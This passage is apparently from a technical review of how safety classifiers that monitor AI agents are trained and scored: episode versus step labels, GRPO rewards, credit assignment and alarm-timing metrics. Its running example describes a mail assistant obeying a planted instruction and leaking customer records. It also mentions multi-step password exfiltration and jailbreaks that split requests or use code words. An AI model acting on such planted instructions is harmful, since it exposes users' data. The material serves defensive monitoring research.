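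The classifiers were not trained comparably. Li and colleagues fine-tuned *AgentDoG* on episode labels, but only with complete runs, and tested it on partial ones. They used most of the other rivals without any training on these benchmarks. They trained TRACES on 60% of each benchmark with a loss designed for prefixes, and chose which version to keep partly by its scores on partial runs. The 82.2 and 62.9 also come from systems built on different language models. With the same underlying model, TRACES led by 82.2 to 58.8 on Qwen and 77.9 to 62.9 on Llama. No rival learned from step labels, so the lead over *AgentDoG* mostly shows that episode labels can produce much better early warnings when the classifier's design and training suit prefixes.

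The team's experiments with its own system are more useful for choosing a method. All of these used the Llama version on ATBench:

| Training method | F1 on whole runs | Unsafe runs flagged before the last step | Precision of early alarms | Early separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACES | 86.3 | 41.4% | 75.9% | 77.9 |
| Without the prefix loss | 80.9 | 33.3% | 71.7% | 71.0 |
| Without the ranking loss | 83.7 | 40.4% | 70.2% | 74.3 |
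| Label copied onto every prefix | 83.0 | 86.9% | 56.6% | 74.2 |
| Steps scored separately, multiple-instance learning | 72.6 | 23.2% | 95.8% | 76.1 |

Copying the label produced a classifier that raised early alarms in most unsafe runs, but almost half of its early alarms were false. Multiple-instance learning raised few early alarms, and nearly all of them were correct. It came within two points of the full system on early separation, even though it judged each step separately and couldn't use what had happened earlier in the run. Combining multiple-instance learning with a memory of earlier steps would be worth testing, but the experiments don't include this. With only about 200 test runs, differences of two or three points could be noise.

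Good early separation may partly reflect the benchmark. The pattern most strongly associated with unsafe runs was a tool returning an irrelevant web page while the agent carried on, and 96.7% of the examples that activated it most came from unsafe runs. An irrelevant page isn't dangerous in itself, and the association may come from how ATBench simulates tools. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen version of TRACES on ATBench and tested it on another benchmark, ASSE-Safety, it scored 62.7 for early separation, compared with 76.9 after training on ASSE-Safety itself. *AgentDoG* scored 58.6 after the same transfer, so most of TRACES's lead disappeared. On ASSE-Security, TRACES kept a lead of 17 points (69.7 against 52.5).

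Even a perfect score of this kind would not be equivalent to a step label, because it predicts how the run will end. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves the same point for outcome-trained models in mathematics. It uses changes in the score instead, marking the first step after which confidence falls by more than a set fraction.

In the mail run, the step this method marks depends heavily on that fraction. Suppose the model's confidence in a safe ending is 0.90 for three steps, then falls to 0.55 when the planted instruction appears at step 4 (a relative drop of 39%), to 0.40 after the lookup (27%) and to 0.03 after the email (93%). With a cutoff of 30%, the method marks step 4, where the assistant has done nothing wrong. With a cutoff of 50%, it marks the email. The developer would need some step labels to choose the cutoff.

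### Risks that exist only across steps

Episode labels might be the better choice when no single action is unsafe. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for agents that operate computers. Reading a configuration file, installing a package and contacting a server can each be a normal part of debugging, but together they can send a company's passwords to an attacker. Whether the last action is safe depends on what the agent read earlier, so *BraveGuard* labels each run as a whole.

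Researchers turned threats from research papers and security reports into 7,308 tasks and had an agent called OpenClaw carry out tasks. They trained existing guard models on the recorded runs, using one safe or unsafe label per run. On the AgentHazard benchmark, with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, the trained guards averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for seven off-the-shelf guards.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is. Four of the seven off-the-shelf guards caught fewer than 4% of unsafe runs. The reported scores imply that about 195 of the 263 test runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would be right 74% of the time. The three trained guards caught 89% to 93% of unsafe runs, but the scores imply that they passed only 53% to 62% of safe ones. No guard in the test was trained on the same runs with step labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether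 episode labels suit these risks better.

The argument rules out labeling each action in isolation, but an annotator can label a step in light of all the earlier ones. Someone labeling the password theft can read what the agent collected and then mark the connection to the attacker's server, just as an annotator can mark the fourth $3,000 payment. The classifier needs access to the earlier steps whether people label steps or whole episodes.

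Results from chat support this distinction. Some jailbreaks scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a program, or have the model answer in code words that mean nothing without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate prompt and response classifiers, but two in 226,000 against a single classifier that read both. The single classifier still classified the response continuously as the model wrote it.

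Episode labels have a clearer advantage when the fault is an omission, such as never revoking the contractor's access. There may be no step to mark until the run ends, but an episode label can record the fault directly. This label is little help to a pre-execution monitor, because there is no unsafe action to block.

BraveGuard's other experiments suggest that the choice of training runs matters a great deal. One guard, trained with episode labels each time, had an F1 of 62.2 when its tasks came from a fixed list of threats. Its F1 rose to 78.9 when the team added threats from recent research, and to 89.2 when they also generated new tasks around the guard's mistakes.

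### What the theory proves

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the strongest theoretical case for episode labels. They study reinforcement learning from recorded runs, where the aim is to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions). They prove that a developer who sees only the total reward for each run needs no more data than one who sees the reward for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the run.

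Their method fits a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the step rewards in each recorded run add up as closely as possible to the observed total. The developer then fills in the missing step rewards with r̂ and uses any algorithm designed for step rewards. If J(π) is the true average total for policy π, and Ĵ(π) is the average according to r̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ

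|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / N )

H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded runs and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". The coverage C is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the recorded policy to reach a given situation and take a given action there.

The important advance is that C concerns single steps, whereas earlier analyses of run totals compared the probabilities of whole runs. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, a new policy always takes an action that the recorded policy took half the time. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is 2, while the whole-run ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

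The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the recorded runs are independent samples from one policy that covers everything the new policy does. The number of runs needed to keep the same bound also grows with the cube of the number of steps. Going from seven steps to 49 takes 7³ = 343 times as many runs, although a bound of this kind may overstate the real need.

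A run with three violations gets the same "unsafe" label as a run with one, so a safety label isn't a count of violations summed over steps. A developer can still make the rewards sum to the episode label by giving 1 to the boundary step, where the first violation occurs, and 0 to every other step. But whether a violation is the first depends on the earlier steps, so the "situation" at each step has to include them. If it includes the complete record, as it does for a monitor that reads the whole prefix, the last situation and action together identify the entire run. C is then as large as the whole-run ratio, and the theorem loses its main advantage.

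The bound also concerns the average total under a policy, which can be exactly right when the step scores are wrong. Suppose the mail assistant always looks up the outsider's address and then either sends the records, for a total of 1, or stops, for a total of 0. These step rewards fit every run:

| Solution | Look up the address | Send the records | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
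| Also fits | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two solutions agree on every policy's rating, so either one works for training an agent. But a monitor using the second would give the lookup and the leak the same score. Requiring step rewards to be nonnegative would rule out the second solution, because every step in a run that totals zero would then have to score zero. Multiple-instance learning uses the same fact when it treats every step of a safe run as safe. This constraint still can't distinguish between steps that appear only in unsafe runs.

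Jia and colleagues also prove a second result, for developers who can rerun an agent from intermediate steps or check its final result. The advantage of an action is the expected result after taking it minus the expected result before. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward for finding the best policy, while using the expected result itself can lead to a worse one. This supports AutoPSV's use of changes in the score, but the result is again about training an agent, and it doesn't guarantee that the largest change falls on the step that broke a rule.

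The theorems therefore show that a single label per run can give a classifier enough information to learn from. They don't guarantee correct step scores, and their coverage assumption is especially hard to meet in safety work because attackers deliberately look for runs unlike anything in the training data.

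## How is a reward given to each verdict, and which way works best?

A developer who trains a classifier by reinforcement learning has to decide how many points to give each verdict, and which verdicts to credit or blame when the classifier judges a whole run.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

The developers of DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, introduced GRPO in 2024, and several safety classifiers now use versions of it. The classifier reads one prompt, such as the mail run up to step 6, and writes a group of answers. It samples with some randomness, so the answers differ. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and the answer's advantage is

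Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the classifier writes four answers, and two correctly say "unsafe". The four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

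Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more probable and those of the others less probable. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the classifier wrote it. The program maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a bad answer gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%. This keeps one lucky or unlucky group from changing the classifier too much.

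*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer contains the correct observation that the document has a planted instruction, but ends with the verdict "safe", training makes the observation less likely along with the wrong verdict. And if all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the classifier learns nothing from that prompt, even if every answer was wrong.

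### Points for the verdict and for the reason

Mou and colleagues trained their classifier, TS-Guard, with a reward that has three equal parts. For each proposed tool call, TS-Guard says whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The reward is

r = 1 − ⅓ [wrong about the request] − ⅓ [wrong about the attack] − ⅓ [wrong safety rating]

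where each bracket is 1 if the mistake occurred and 0 otherwise. The classifier writes 16 answers per prompt.

Zheng and colleagues give StepGuard credit for the type of risk only if the verdict is right:

r = 0.5 [right verdict] + 0.5 [right verdict and right risk type]

At step 6 of the mail run, the user's request is harmless, the email follows a planted instruction and sending it is unsafe. If the classifier gets the request right, the two rewards compare as follows:

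| Answer at step 6 | TS-Guard's reward | StepGuard's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, because of the planted instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe, but misses the planted instruction | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Safe, although it notices the planted instruction | 0.67 | 0 |
| Safe, and misses the planted instruction | 0.33 | 0 |

TS-Guard gives a monitor no less reward for letting the records go than for stopping them for the wrong reason. StepGuard's reward prioritizes the verdict, which seems better for a monitor whose main job is to block the email.

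The extra answers are still useful. Mou and colleagues report that rewarding all three gave higher F1 scores and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone. An agent can also use the explanation to correct itself. In one test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating and 7.0% when it received TS-Guard's full output. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks with the full output (58.1% against 52.5%). In the mail run, the assistant could use the full output to ignore the document's instruction and continue with the invoices.

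Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard on TS-Bench, their collection of labeled tool calls, with 2,193 steps for training and 7,188 for testing. When they counted "controversial" as unsafe, TS-Guard's F1 ranged from 86.2 to 94.8 across the three test sets. The highest score was on runs from a dataset that also supplied training examples, though those examples came from other fields of work.

On the test set built from AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks, TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe steps if "controversial" counted as a catch, but only 52.8% if it didn't. It therefore rated more than a third of the unsafe steps "controversial", although no step in this set has that as its true label. The reward subtracts the same third whether the classifier calls an unsafe step "controversial" or "safe", so training doesn't favor "controversial", the less serious mistake.

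### Correcting a tilt toward one verdict

A classifier can have a high average reward even when it is much more accurate on one kind of step than the other. After supervised training, StepGuard was right on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it blocked too much. Zheng and colleagues corrected this with Balance-GRPO, which multiplies each advantage by two weights.

The first weight corrects for unequal class sizes. If a batch has |B| examples and nₖ of them belong to class k, each example in that class gets a weight of |B| / (2nₖ), within limits. The second weight depends on Δ, the classifier's accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured on the answers it has just written. If Δ is negative, safe examples get a weight of 1 + 2|Δ| and unsafe ones keep a weight of 1. If Δ is positive, unsafe examples get the extra weight instead. For instance, if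 the target gap is zero and accuracy is 75% on safe examples and 88% on unsafe ones, Δ is −0.13 and safe examples get a weight of 1.26. The extra weight shrinks as the gap closes, and there is no correction for gaps below two percentage points.

The table compares this with simpler remedies. J is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

| Training | Accuracy on safe examples | Accuracy on unsafe examples | Gap | J |
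|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 60.4 |
| More safe examples | 84.5 | 76.2 | 8.3 | 60.7 |
| GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 13.0 | 63.6 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 | 62.9 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4 | 86.4 | 8.0 | 64.8 |

Balance-GRPO reduced the gap between safe and unsafe examples from 13.0 to 8.0. Fixed weights of 1.5 for safe examples and 0.5 for unsafe ones overcorrected, producing a gap of almost the same size in the other direction and leaving the classifier worse at catching unsafe actions. A weight that responds to the current gap avoids this. Still, J rose by only 1.2 points over ordinary GRPO, because a 3.1-point gain on safe examples came with a 1.9-point loss on unsafe ones.

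The trade-off looks better when the classifier guards a working agent. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 85.3% of its legitimate tasks with the GRPO version and 90.7% with the Balance-GRPO version, while the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. On 100 human-checked recorded runs from a source unrelated to the training data, the GRPO version correctly classified 34 of the 50 safe runs and 41 of the 50 unsafe ones, compared with 38 and 44 for Balance-GRPO. Both classes improved, but by only seven runs in total. Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluations three times but did not repeat the training, so it is unclear how much of these gains another training run would reproduce.

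Half of StepGuard's training examples are single steps and the rest are complete runs with one verdict each, so its results don't isolate the effect of rewarding steps.

### A reward that depends on the stage

TS-Guard and StepGuard learn whether an action is unsafe. StepSafe also learns which response fits the moment, because it can continue, ask for clarification or stop. Gu and colleagues score these responses using the three annotated landmarks, which are the signal, the boundary and the last preventable step:

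| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run, or before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the mail run, asking about the address lookup at step 5 earns the full point. Stopping there earns half a point, because it prevents the leak but gives up the rest of the task, which might still be completed after asking.

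Raising the reward from 1 to 1.25 for correctly continuing before the signal increased StepSafe's pass rate from 80.0% to 84.3%, but it also increased the miss rate from 27.6% to 32.4% and lowered J from 53.0 to 48.3. An operator can therefore adjust the rewards to choose between safety and fewer interruptions. Two training methods can also score differently just because one of their rewards makes the classifier more cautious.

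Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, score the same situation differently. Their classifier is small enough to run on a phone and judges an agent that operates phone apps. It gives a safety verdict and a separate decision to allow or block, and the reward has a part for each. The verdict earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, except that calling a step unsafe earns 0 when it's unclear whether a button such as "Send" would complete the action. The decision earns:

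- +2 for blocking the step that commits the violation, and −2 for allowing it
- 0 for either choice earlier in the window when intervention is justified
- +1 for allowing a step outside that window, and −1 for blocking it

If the window in the mail run opens at step 5, MobileGrail's reward gives a classifier full credit for allowing the lookup and blocking the email. StepSafe's reward counts allowing the lookup as a mistake. Which reward is better depends on how much an operator values an early question. But MobileGrail's is less sensitive to exactly where the annotator started the window, because moving the start by one step replaces a reward of +1 or −1 with zero, while under StepSafe's it reverses the preferred response.

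In the version built on a Qwen model, reinforcement learning with this reward cut premature blocks from 11.0% to 5.2% of violations and raised the share caught at the committing step from 71.4% to 76.2%. In a version built on another model, premature blocks fell from 9.7% to 3.8%, but the share of violations allowed through rose from 22.8% to 30.0%. The same reward can therefore make one classifier more accurate while mostly making another block less often.

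### Who gets the credit in the mail run

TS-Guard and StepGuard mostly avoid the credit assignment problem because each of their step-level prompts contains one prefix and requires one verdict, and GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The problem arises when the classifier judges a run step by step and the training program has to spread a result over all its verdicts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, covers 56 credit assignment methods and sorts them by the level at which they assign credit and by how they compute it.

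StepSafe trains the classifier by replaying recorded runs one action at a time. If the classifier continues, it sees the next recorded action. If it asks or stops, the replay ends. Each run gets eight replays, but four are enough to show the problem. Suppose the classifier continues through step 5 of the mail run in all four replays. At step 6, it stops the email in two replays and allows it in the other two.

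Episode-level GRPO gives each replay one reward, here 1, 1, 0 and 0. The resulting advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and each applies to every verdict in its replay. All four replays made the same correct decision at step 1, but training encourages that decision in two replays and discourages it in the other two.

Plain step-level GRPO scores each verdict separately, then compares that score with the scores of all 24 verdicts from the replays of that run. Under StepSafe's schedule, the 16 verdicts at steps 1 to 4 earn +1, the four at step 5 earn −1, and the four at step 6 split evenly between +1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each mistake gets −1.73.

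StepSafe compares each verdict only with others at the same prefix. Its advantage is the verdict's own score minus the average score of the others:

Aᵢ = σᵢ − (sum of the other scores) / (n − 1)

where σᵢ is the score from the schedule and n is the number of replays that reached the prefix. At step 6, a replay that stops scores +1, and the other three score +1, −1 and −1. Its advantage is 1 − (−1/3) = +4/3. A replay that continues gets −1 − (1/3) = −4/3.

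| Verdict | Episode-level GRPO | Plain step-level GRPO | Same prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–4, continue (right), in a replay that later stops the email | +1 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Steps 1–4, continue (right), in a replay that later allows it | −1 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Step 5, continue (wrong), in a replay that later stops the email | +1 | −1.73 | 0 |
| Step 5, continue (wrong), in a replay that later allows it | −1 | −1.73 | 0 |
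| Step 6, stop (right) | +1 | +0.58 | +4/3 |
| Step 6, continue (wrong) | −1 | −1.73 | −4/3 |

Comparing verdicts at the same prefix puts all the credit on step 6, the only step where the replays differed. The correct verdicts at steps 1 to 4 get zero. Step 5 also gets zero because all four replays made the same mistake there, so the classifier learns nothing about the lookup.

Episode-level GRPO does no better at step 5, because its two positive and two negative advantages cancel. They also cancel at steps 1 to 4, so the method doesn't systematically teach the wrong lesson there, but it adds noise that takes more replays to average out. Plain step-level GRPO is the only one of the three that discourages the mistake at step 5. Its weakness is that 16 of the 18 verdicts it encourages are routine decisions to continue, and only two are decisions to stop.

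GiGPO, a fourth method, also compares verdicts at the same point in the run, but it scores each one by the rewards from that point onward. If the program simply adds up those rewards, each verdict at step 1 gets a total of 4 in the replays that stop the email and 2 in the others. Subtracting the average of 3 gives +1 and −1, as in episode-level GRPO.

StepSafe also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose two replays ask at step 5, scoring +1, and two stop, scoring +0.5. Their advantages are +1/3 and −1/3, a quarter the size of the advantages for catching or missing the email. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn them into +1 and −1, so a mild preference for asking would count as much as preventing the leak.

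Ignoring later steps makes sense in a replay because the recorded actions stay the same regardless of the classifier's verdict. With a live agent, a question or an explanation at step 5 could change what happens at step 6, so later results would help in judging the earlier verdict.

### How much the choice of comparison matters

Gu and colleagues tested the four methods by training the same four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with each one and no supervised training beforehand:

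| Method | Miss rate | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-level GRPO | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| Plain step-level GRPO | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| GiGPO | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| Same-prefix comparison | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Same-prefix comparison has the best J, but it beats episode-level GRPO by only 1.6 points. The team trained the finished StepSafe with three random seeds, and J had a standard deviation of 0.8. If the methods in the table vary by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2 = 1.1. Two equally good methods would then differ by 1.6 or more about one time in six. The real uncertainty may be larger, since late in training, J on the validation set fluctuated more than twice as much for episode-level GRPO as for StepSafe.

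The lower miss rate is also partly a trade-off against passing safe runs. Compared with episode-level GRPO, same-prefix comparison missed a share of unsafe runs that was 5.1 percentage points lower, but the share of safe runs it passed was also 3.3 points lower.

This experiment also doesn't compare step labels with episode labels. Gu and colleagues give no formula for the episode-level reward, but their analysis implies that a replay succeeds if the classifier intervenes inside the annotated window. The annotator had to label steps to define that window, so episode-level GRPO probably used the step labels too and differed in how it assigned credit. A reward based only on the episode label might do worse, because stopping an unsafe run at its first step would count as a success.

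Same-prefix comparison also had the advantage of being the only method in the test that gave safe and intervention steps equal total weight. The reward schedule seems to have added little to J. Same-prefix comparison scored 41.2 with the full schedule and 41.0 with a simple reward of 1 for correctly choosing whether to intervene and 0 otherwise. The schedule did change the classifier's behavior, because the simple reward doesn't distinguish asking from stopping. The classifier stopped 71.7% of unsafe runs at some point with the full schedule, compared with 62.9% with the simple reward.

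The more reliable result is the 6.4-point gap between same-prefix comparison and plain step-level GRPO. When the program compared verdicts from unrelated stages of a run, rewarding individual steps produced a lower J than giving one reward for the whole replay. This supports the argument for comparing verdicts that share a prefix, though the difference in class weights may account for some of the gap.

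### Supervised training did more than the choice of reward

The finished StepSafe starts with supervised training on 2,402 key steps. That stage raised J more than reinforcement learning did afterward:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Labeled steps | Miss rate | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 64.1% | 28.5 |
| Supervised, one step at a time | 22,000 | 67.1% | 86.3% | 24.5 |
| Supervised, fewer "continue" steps | 6,500 | 38.7% | 79.2% | 40.1 |
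| Supervised, one conversation per run | 22,000 | 31.5% | 70.7% | 44.6 |
| Supervised, key steps | 2,402 | 35.4% | 81.8% | 46.2 |
| Key steps, then same-prefix reinforcement learning | 2,402, then 22,000 | 27.2% | 79.1% | 51.9 |
| The same, with self-distillation | 2,402, then 22,000 | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |

Training on all 22,000 steps one at a time lowered J below the untrained model's. A lower alarm threshold might have reversed some of the drop, but the team didn't test one.

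Gu and colleagues describe the key steps as balanced, but 1,922 of the 2,402 (80%) have the target "continue", compared with 85% of the full set. This small difference is unlikely to explain why the key steps worked so much better. The format seems to matter too. Putting the same 22,000 labels into one conversation per run, instead of separate examples, raised J by 20 points. The experiments don't show why, but they do show that step labels can fail to help if the developer presents them badly.

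Reinforcement learning after the key-step stage raised J by 5.7 points, more than any of the supervised alternatives did. This gain is several times the variation between seeds, so it is better evidence for step rewards than the comparison of estimators is. However, some of the gain may come from the 20,000 additional labels and the constructed pairs of safe and unsafe runs, which were introduced only at this stage.

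Studies disagree on whether supervised training should come before reinforcement learning. Adding it raised the score of same-prefix reinforcement learning from 41.2 to 51.9, but Mou and colleagues found that TS-Guard generalized best without it. They suggest that supervised training made the model's answers too similar for GRPO, which needs varied answers to compare. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell from 0.74 to 0.61. StepSafe may have needed the supervised stage more because its verdict has ten fields, including the type of violation and the evidence for it, and an untrained model has to learn this format as well as the judgment.

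Comparing finished classifiers doesn't show which reward is best either. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, TS-Guard had a J of 37.2, StepGuard 46.2 and StepSafe 53.0. But the three systems learned from different data, and StepSafe already matched StepGuard after its supervised stage, before it received any reward.

### When every answer is wrong

Zeros like the one at step 5 of the mail run are common. Gu and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from the supervised model at each of 4,111 training prefixes. All eight were right at 54.8% of the prefixes and all eight were wrong at 5.0%, so comparing verdicts at the same prefix initially gave no training signal at about 60% of them. That does no harm where the classifier is already right, but the 5% where it is always wrong are the cases that most need correcting.

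More replays help, but they may not be enough if the classifier rarely questions the step. If it has a 10% chance of questioning the lookup at step 5, the chance that every replay misses it is 66% with four replays, 43% with eight and 19% with 16. If it has only a 1% chance, all 16 replays miss it 85% of the time.

MobileGrail's training ran into the same limit. After supervised training, the Qwen version already allowed nearly every harmless step. In 90% of the groups from harmless runs, every answer was "allow". Rewards differed within only 8% of those groups, compared with 96% of the groups from the committing steps of unsafe runs. So reinforcement learning didn't reduce this version's false alarms, and it blocked 14.3% of harmless runs before and 15.7% after. The weaker model's answers disagreed more often, which gave it more to learn from, and its false-alarm rate fell from 24.3% to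 16.2%.

A reward with several parts can break some of these ties, but it may then reinforce a wrong verdict. Suppose TS-Guard wrongly rates the lookup safe in all four of its answers at step 5, but in two of them it identifies that the lookup follows the planted instruction. Those two answers score 0.67 and get an advantage of +1 from GRPO, while the other two score 0.33 and get −1. Training then reinforces answers that identify the attack but still rate it safe. This may still be progress if identifying the attack leads to better verdicts later. StepGuard's reward gives all four answers zero, so the classifier learns nothing from them.

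### Giving credit to individual tokens

Gu and colleagues address these ties with self-distillation. The teacher, a copy of the classifier, receives the same prefix as the classifier being trained (the student), plus notes from the annotations. At an intervention step, the notes give the correct verdict, describe the violation and cite the evidence for it. The student writes the answer, and the teacher only computes how probable each token of it is given the prefix and the notes.

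For token j, let

Δⱼ = log p(token j, with the notes) − log p(token j, without the notes)

and let the token's weight be

gⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δⱼ))

Suppose the student gives "planted" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5. Then Δ is log 2.5 = 0.92 and the weight is 0.99. If the student gives "authorized" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.2, Δ is −0.69 and the weight is 0.03. A token to which both give the same probability gets a weight of 0.5. Training pushes up the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its weight. All the weights are positive, but the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to one, so on average the tokens with high weights gain at the expense of the rest.

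Apart from clipping and length adjustments, each token's total credit is

(decision weight × A) + 0.01 × gⱼ

The advantage A is the same for every token in the answer, while g varies by token. At step 5, where A is zero in all four replays, the second term still favors words that identify the lookup as part of the attack.

Safe steps need a different kind of note because they contain no violation to describe. When the teacher had notes only about violations, StepSafe's pass rate fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. The team therefore had the classifier write rules from its own false alarms. The training program logs every intervention on a safe step and groups these interventions by the violation the classifier claimed and the kind of action. Once a group has at least three cases from at least two runs, the classifier writes a rule for when such an action is harmless.

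A rule has to pass a test before the teacher can use it. The program applies it to as many as three of the logged false alarms and five known violations of the same kind, including the most similar one. It admits the rule only if

share of false alarms cleared ≥ ½, and number of violations cleared = 0

Suppose the classifier keeps stopping an assistant that sends records to the company's auditor at the user's request. The rule "sending records outside the company is fine if any instruction names the recipient" would prevent these false alarms, but it would also allow the mail run, where the planted document names the outsider. The program would reject the rule and let the classifier revise it once, with the mail run as a counterexample. The revised rule might require the user to have named the recipient.

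A bad rule can fairly easily pass the test by luck. One that wrongly excuses 20% of violations of its kind would pass five independent checks 33% of the time. The model that wrote the rule also judges whether it applies, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding. These errors do limited harm, though, because only the teacher reads the rules, not the deployed classifier, and the teacher also has the correct verdict.

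With both kinds of notes, the pass rate rose to 80.0% and J to 53.0, compared with 79.1% and 51.9 for same-prefix reinforcement learning alone. Different seeds could produce a 1.1 gain in J. The improvement is clearer on the 327 matched pairs of unsafe and safe runs, where a classifier has to flag the unsafe run and pass the safe one. Reinforcement learning alone had lowered the share of pairs the classifier got right from 70.9% to 68.2%, because it also flagged more of the safe runs. Self-distillation raised the share to 75.5%, or 24 more pairs than reinforcement learning alone. Gu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but the pairs come from only 36 tasks, and pairs from the same task aren't fully independent.

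Self-distillation made less difference to the mistakes it was meant to correct. At the prefixes where all eight verdicts had been wrong, the classifier trained with self-distillation later got 16.9% of its decisions right, compared with 15.1% for the classifier trained without it. The latter improved because training on other prefixes also changed its behavior at these ones.

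## Does step-level training help a classifier find the unsafe step?

J depends on whether a classifier flags a run, not on which step it flags. Two classifiers can have the same J even if one stops the mail assistant as it sends the customer records and the other stops it as it opens the first invoice. To tell them apart, researchers score the position of the first alarm, using several methods that often give conflicting results.

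### Five scores for one alarm

Exact first-step accuracy is the share of unsafe runs in which the classifier raises its first alarm on the boundary step. A less strict measure is the average number of steps between the first alarm and the boundary, calculated only over runs with an alarm.

Felicia and colleagues use an early intervention rate. If the first unsafe step is r and the first alarm comes at step d, the alarm counts as early when

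r ≤ d ≤ r + 3

and the rate is the share of detected unsafe runs that meet this condition. The timing tests in *DreamGuard* instead count alarms that come strictly before the first hazard step. The loosest measure, which the TRACES experiments included, counts any alarm before the last step of the run.

In the mail run the boundary is step 6. If the closing summary is step 7, the five measures score four possible alarms like this:

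| First alarm | Exact | Distance | Early intervention | Before the hazard | Before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, searches the mailbox | No | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step 5, looks up the address | No | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step 6, sends the records | Yes | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Step 7, returns the summary | No | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Each column scores the alarms differently. The early intervention rate gives full credit to an alarm at step 7, after the records have leaked. Counting only alarms before the hazard gives no credit to an alarm at step 6, even though a monitor that blocks the email at that step prevents the leak without interrupting anything harmless.

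The last two measures, which track earliness, mean little without the false-alarm rate. A classifier that flags step 1 of every run does very well on both. It flags before the hazard in every run that doesn't begin with one, and no other classifier can have a longer average head start. But it also flags every safe run, so its J is zero.

This trick doesn't inflate the early intervention rate, but the rate leaves out the unsafe runs that the classifier misses. A classifier that catches only one unsafe run in a hundred still scores 100% if it catches that run on time. Felicia and colleagues point out that multiplying the rate by recall fixes this, because the product is the share of all unsafe runs that get a timely alarm.

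### Changing only the reward or the feedback

The most trustworthy tests keep the model and the recorded runs the same and change only the supervision. Gu and colleagues did this when they compared StepSafe's full reward schedule with the simple reward for choosing correctly whether to intervene. The two gave almost the same J, but the position of the stops differed:

| Unsafe runs | Simple reward | Full schedule |
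|---|---|---|
| First stop exactly at the boundary | 26.5% | 30.7% |
| A stop at any step | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Exact stops as a share of runs with a stop | 42.1% | 42.8% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, makes the result much less impressive. If the classifier trained with the schedule had been no better than the other one at locating the unsafe step, its extra stops alone would have raised the exact share from 26.5% to 30.2%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.2 points gained.

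The two classifiers passed nearly the same share of safe runs (70.1% and 70.3%), so a lower alarm threshold doesn't explain the extra stops. More likely, the schedule turned questions into stops, and this measure counts only stops. An operator may well prefer a stop to a question when the email is about to go out, but replacing questions with stops changes the classifier's response and hardly changes its ability to find the unsafe step.

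Both rewards rely on step labels, since even the simple one uses the annotated window. So the experiment compares finer step rewards with coarser ones, and the finer rewards improve localization very little.

The added feedback in StepSafe did more. In self-distillation, the teacher saw notes on violations and later also the rules from false alarms. Gu and colleagues recorded where the first intervention fell relative to the last preventable step:

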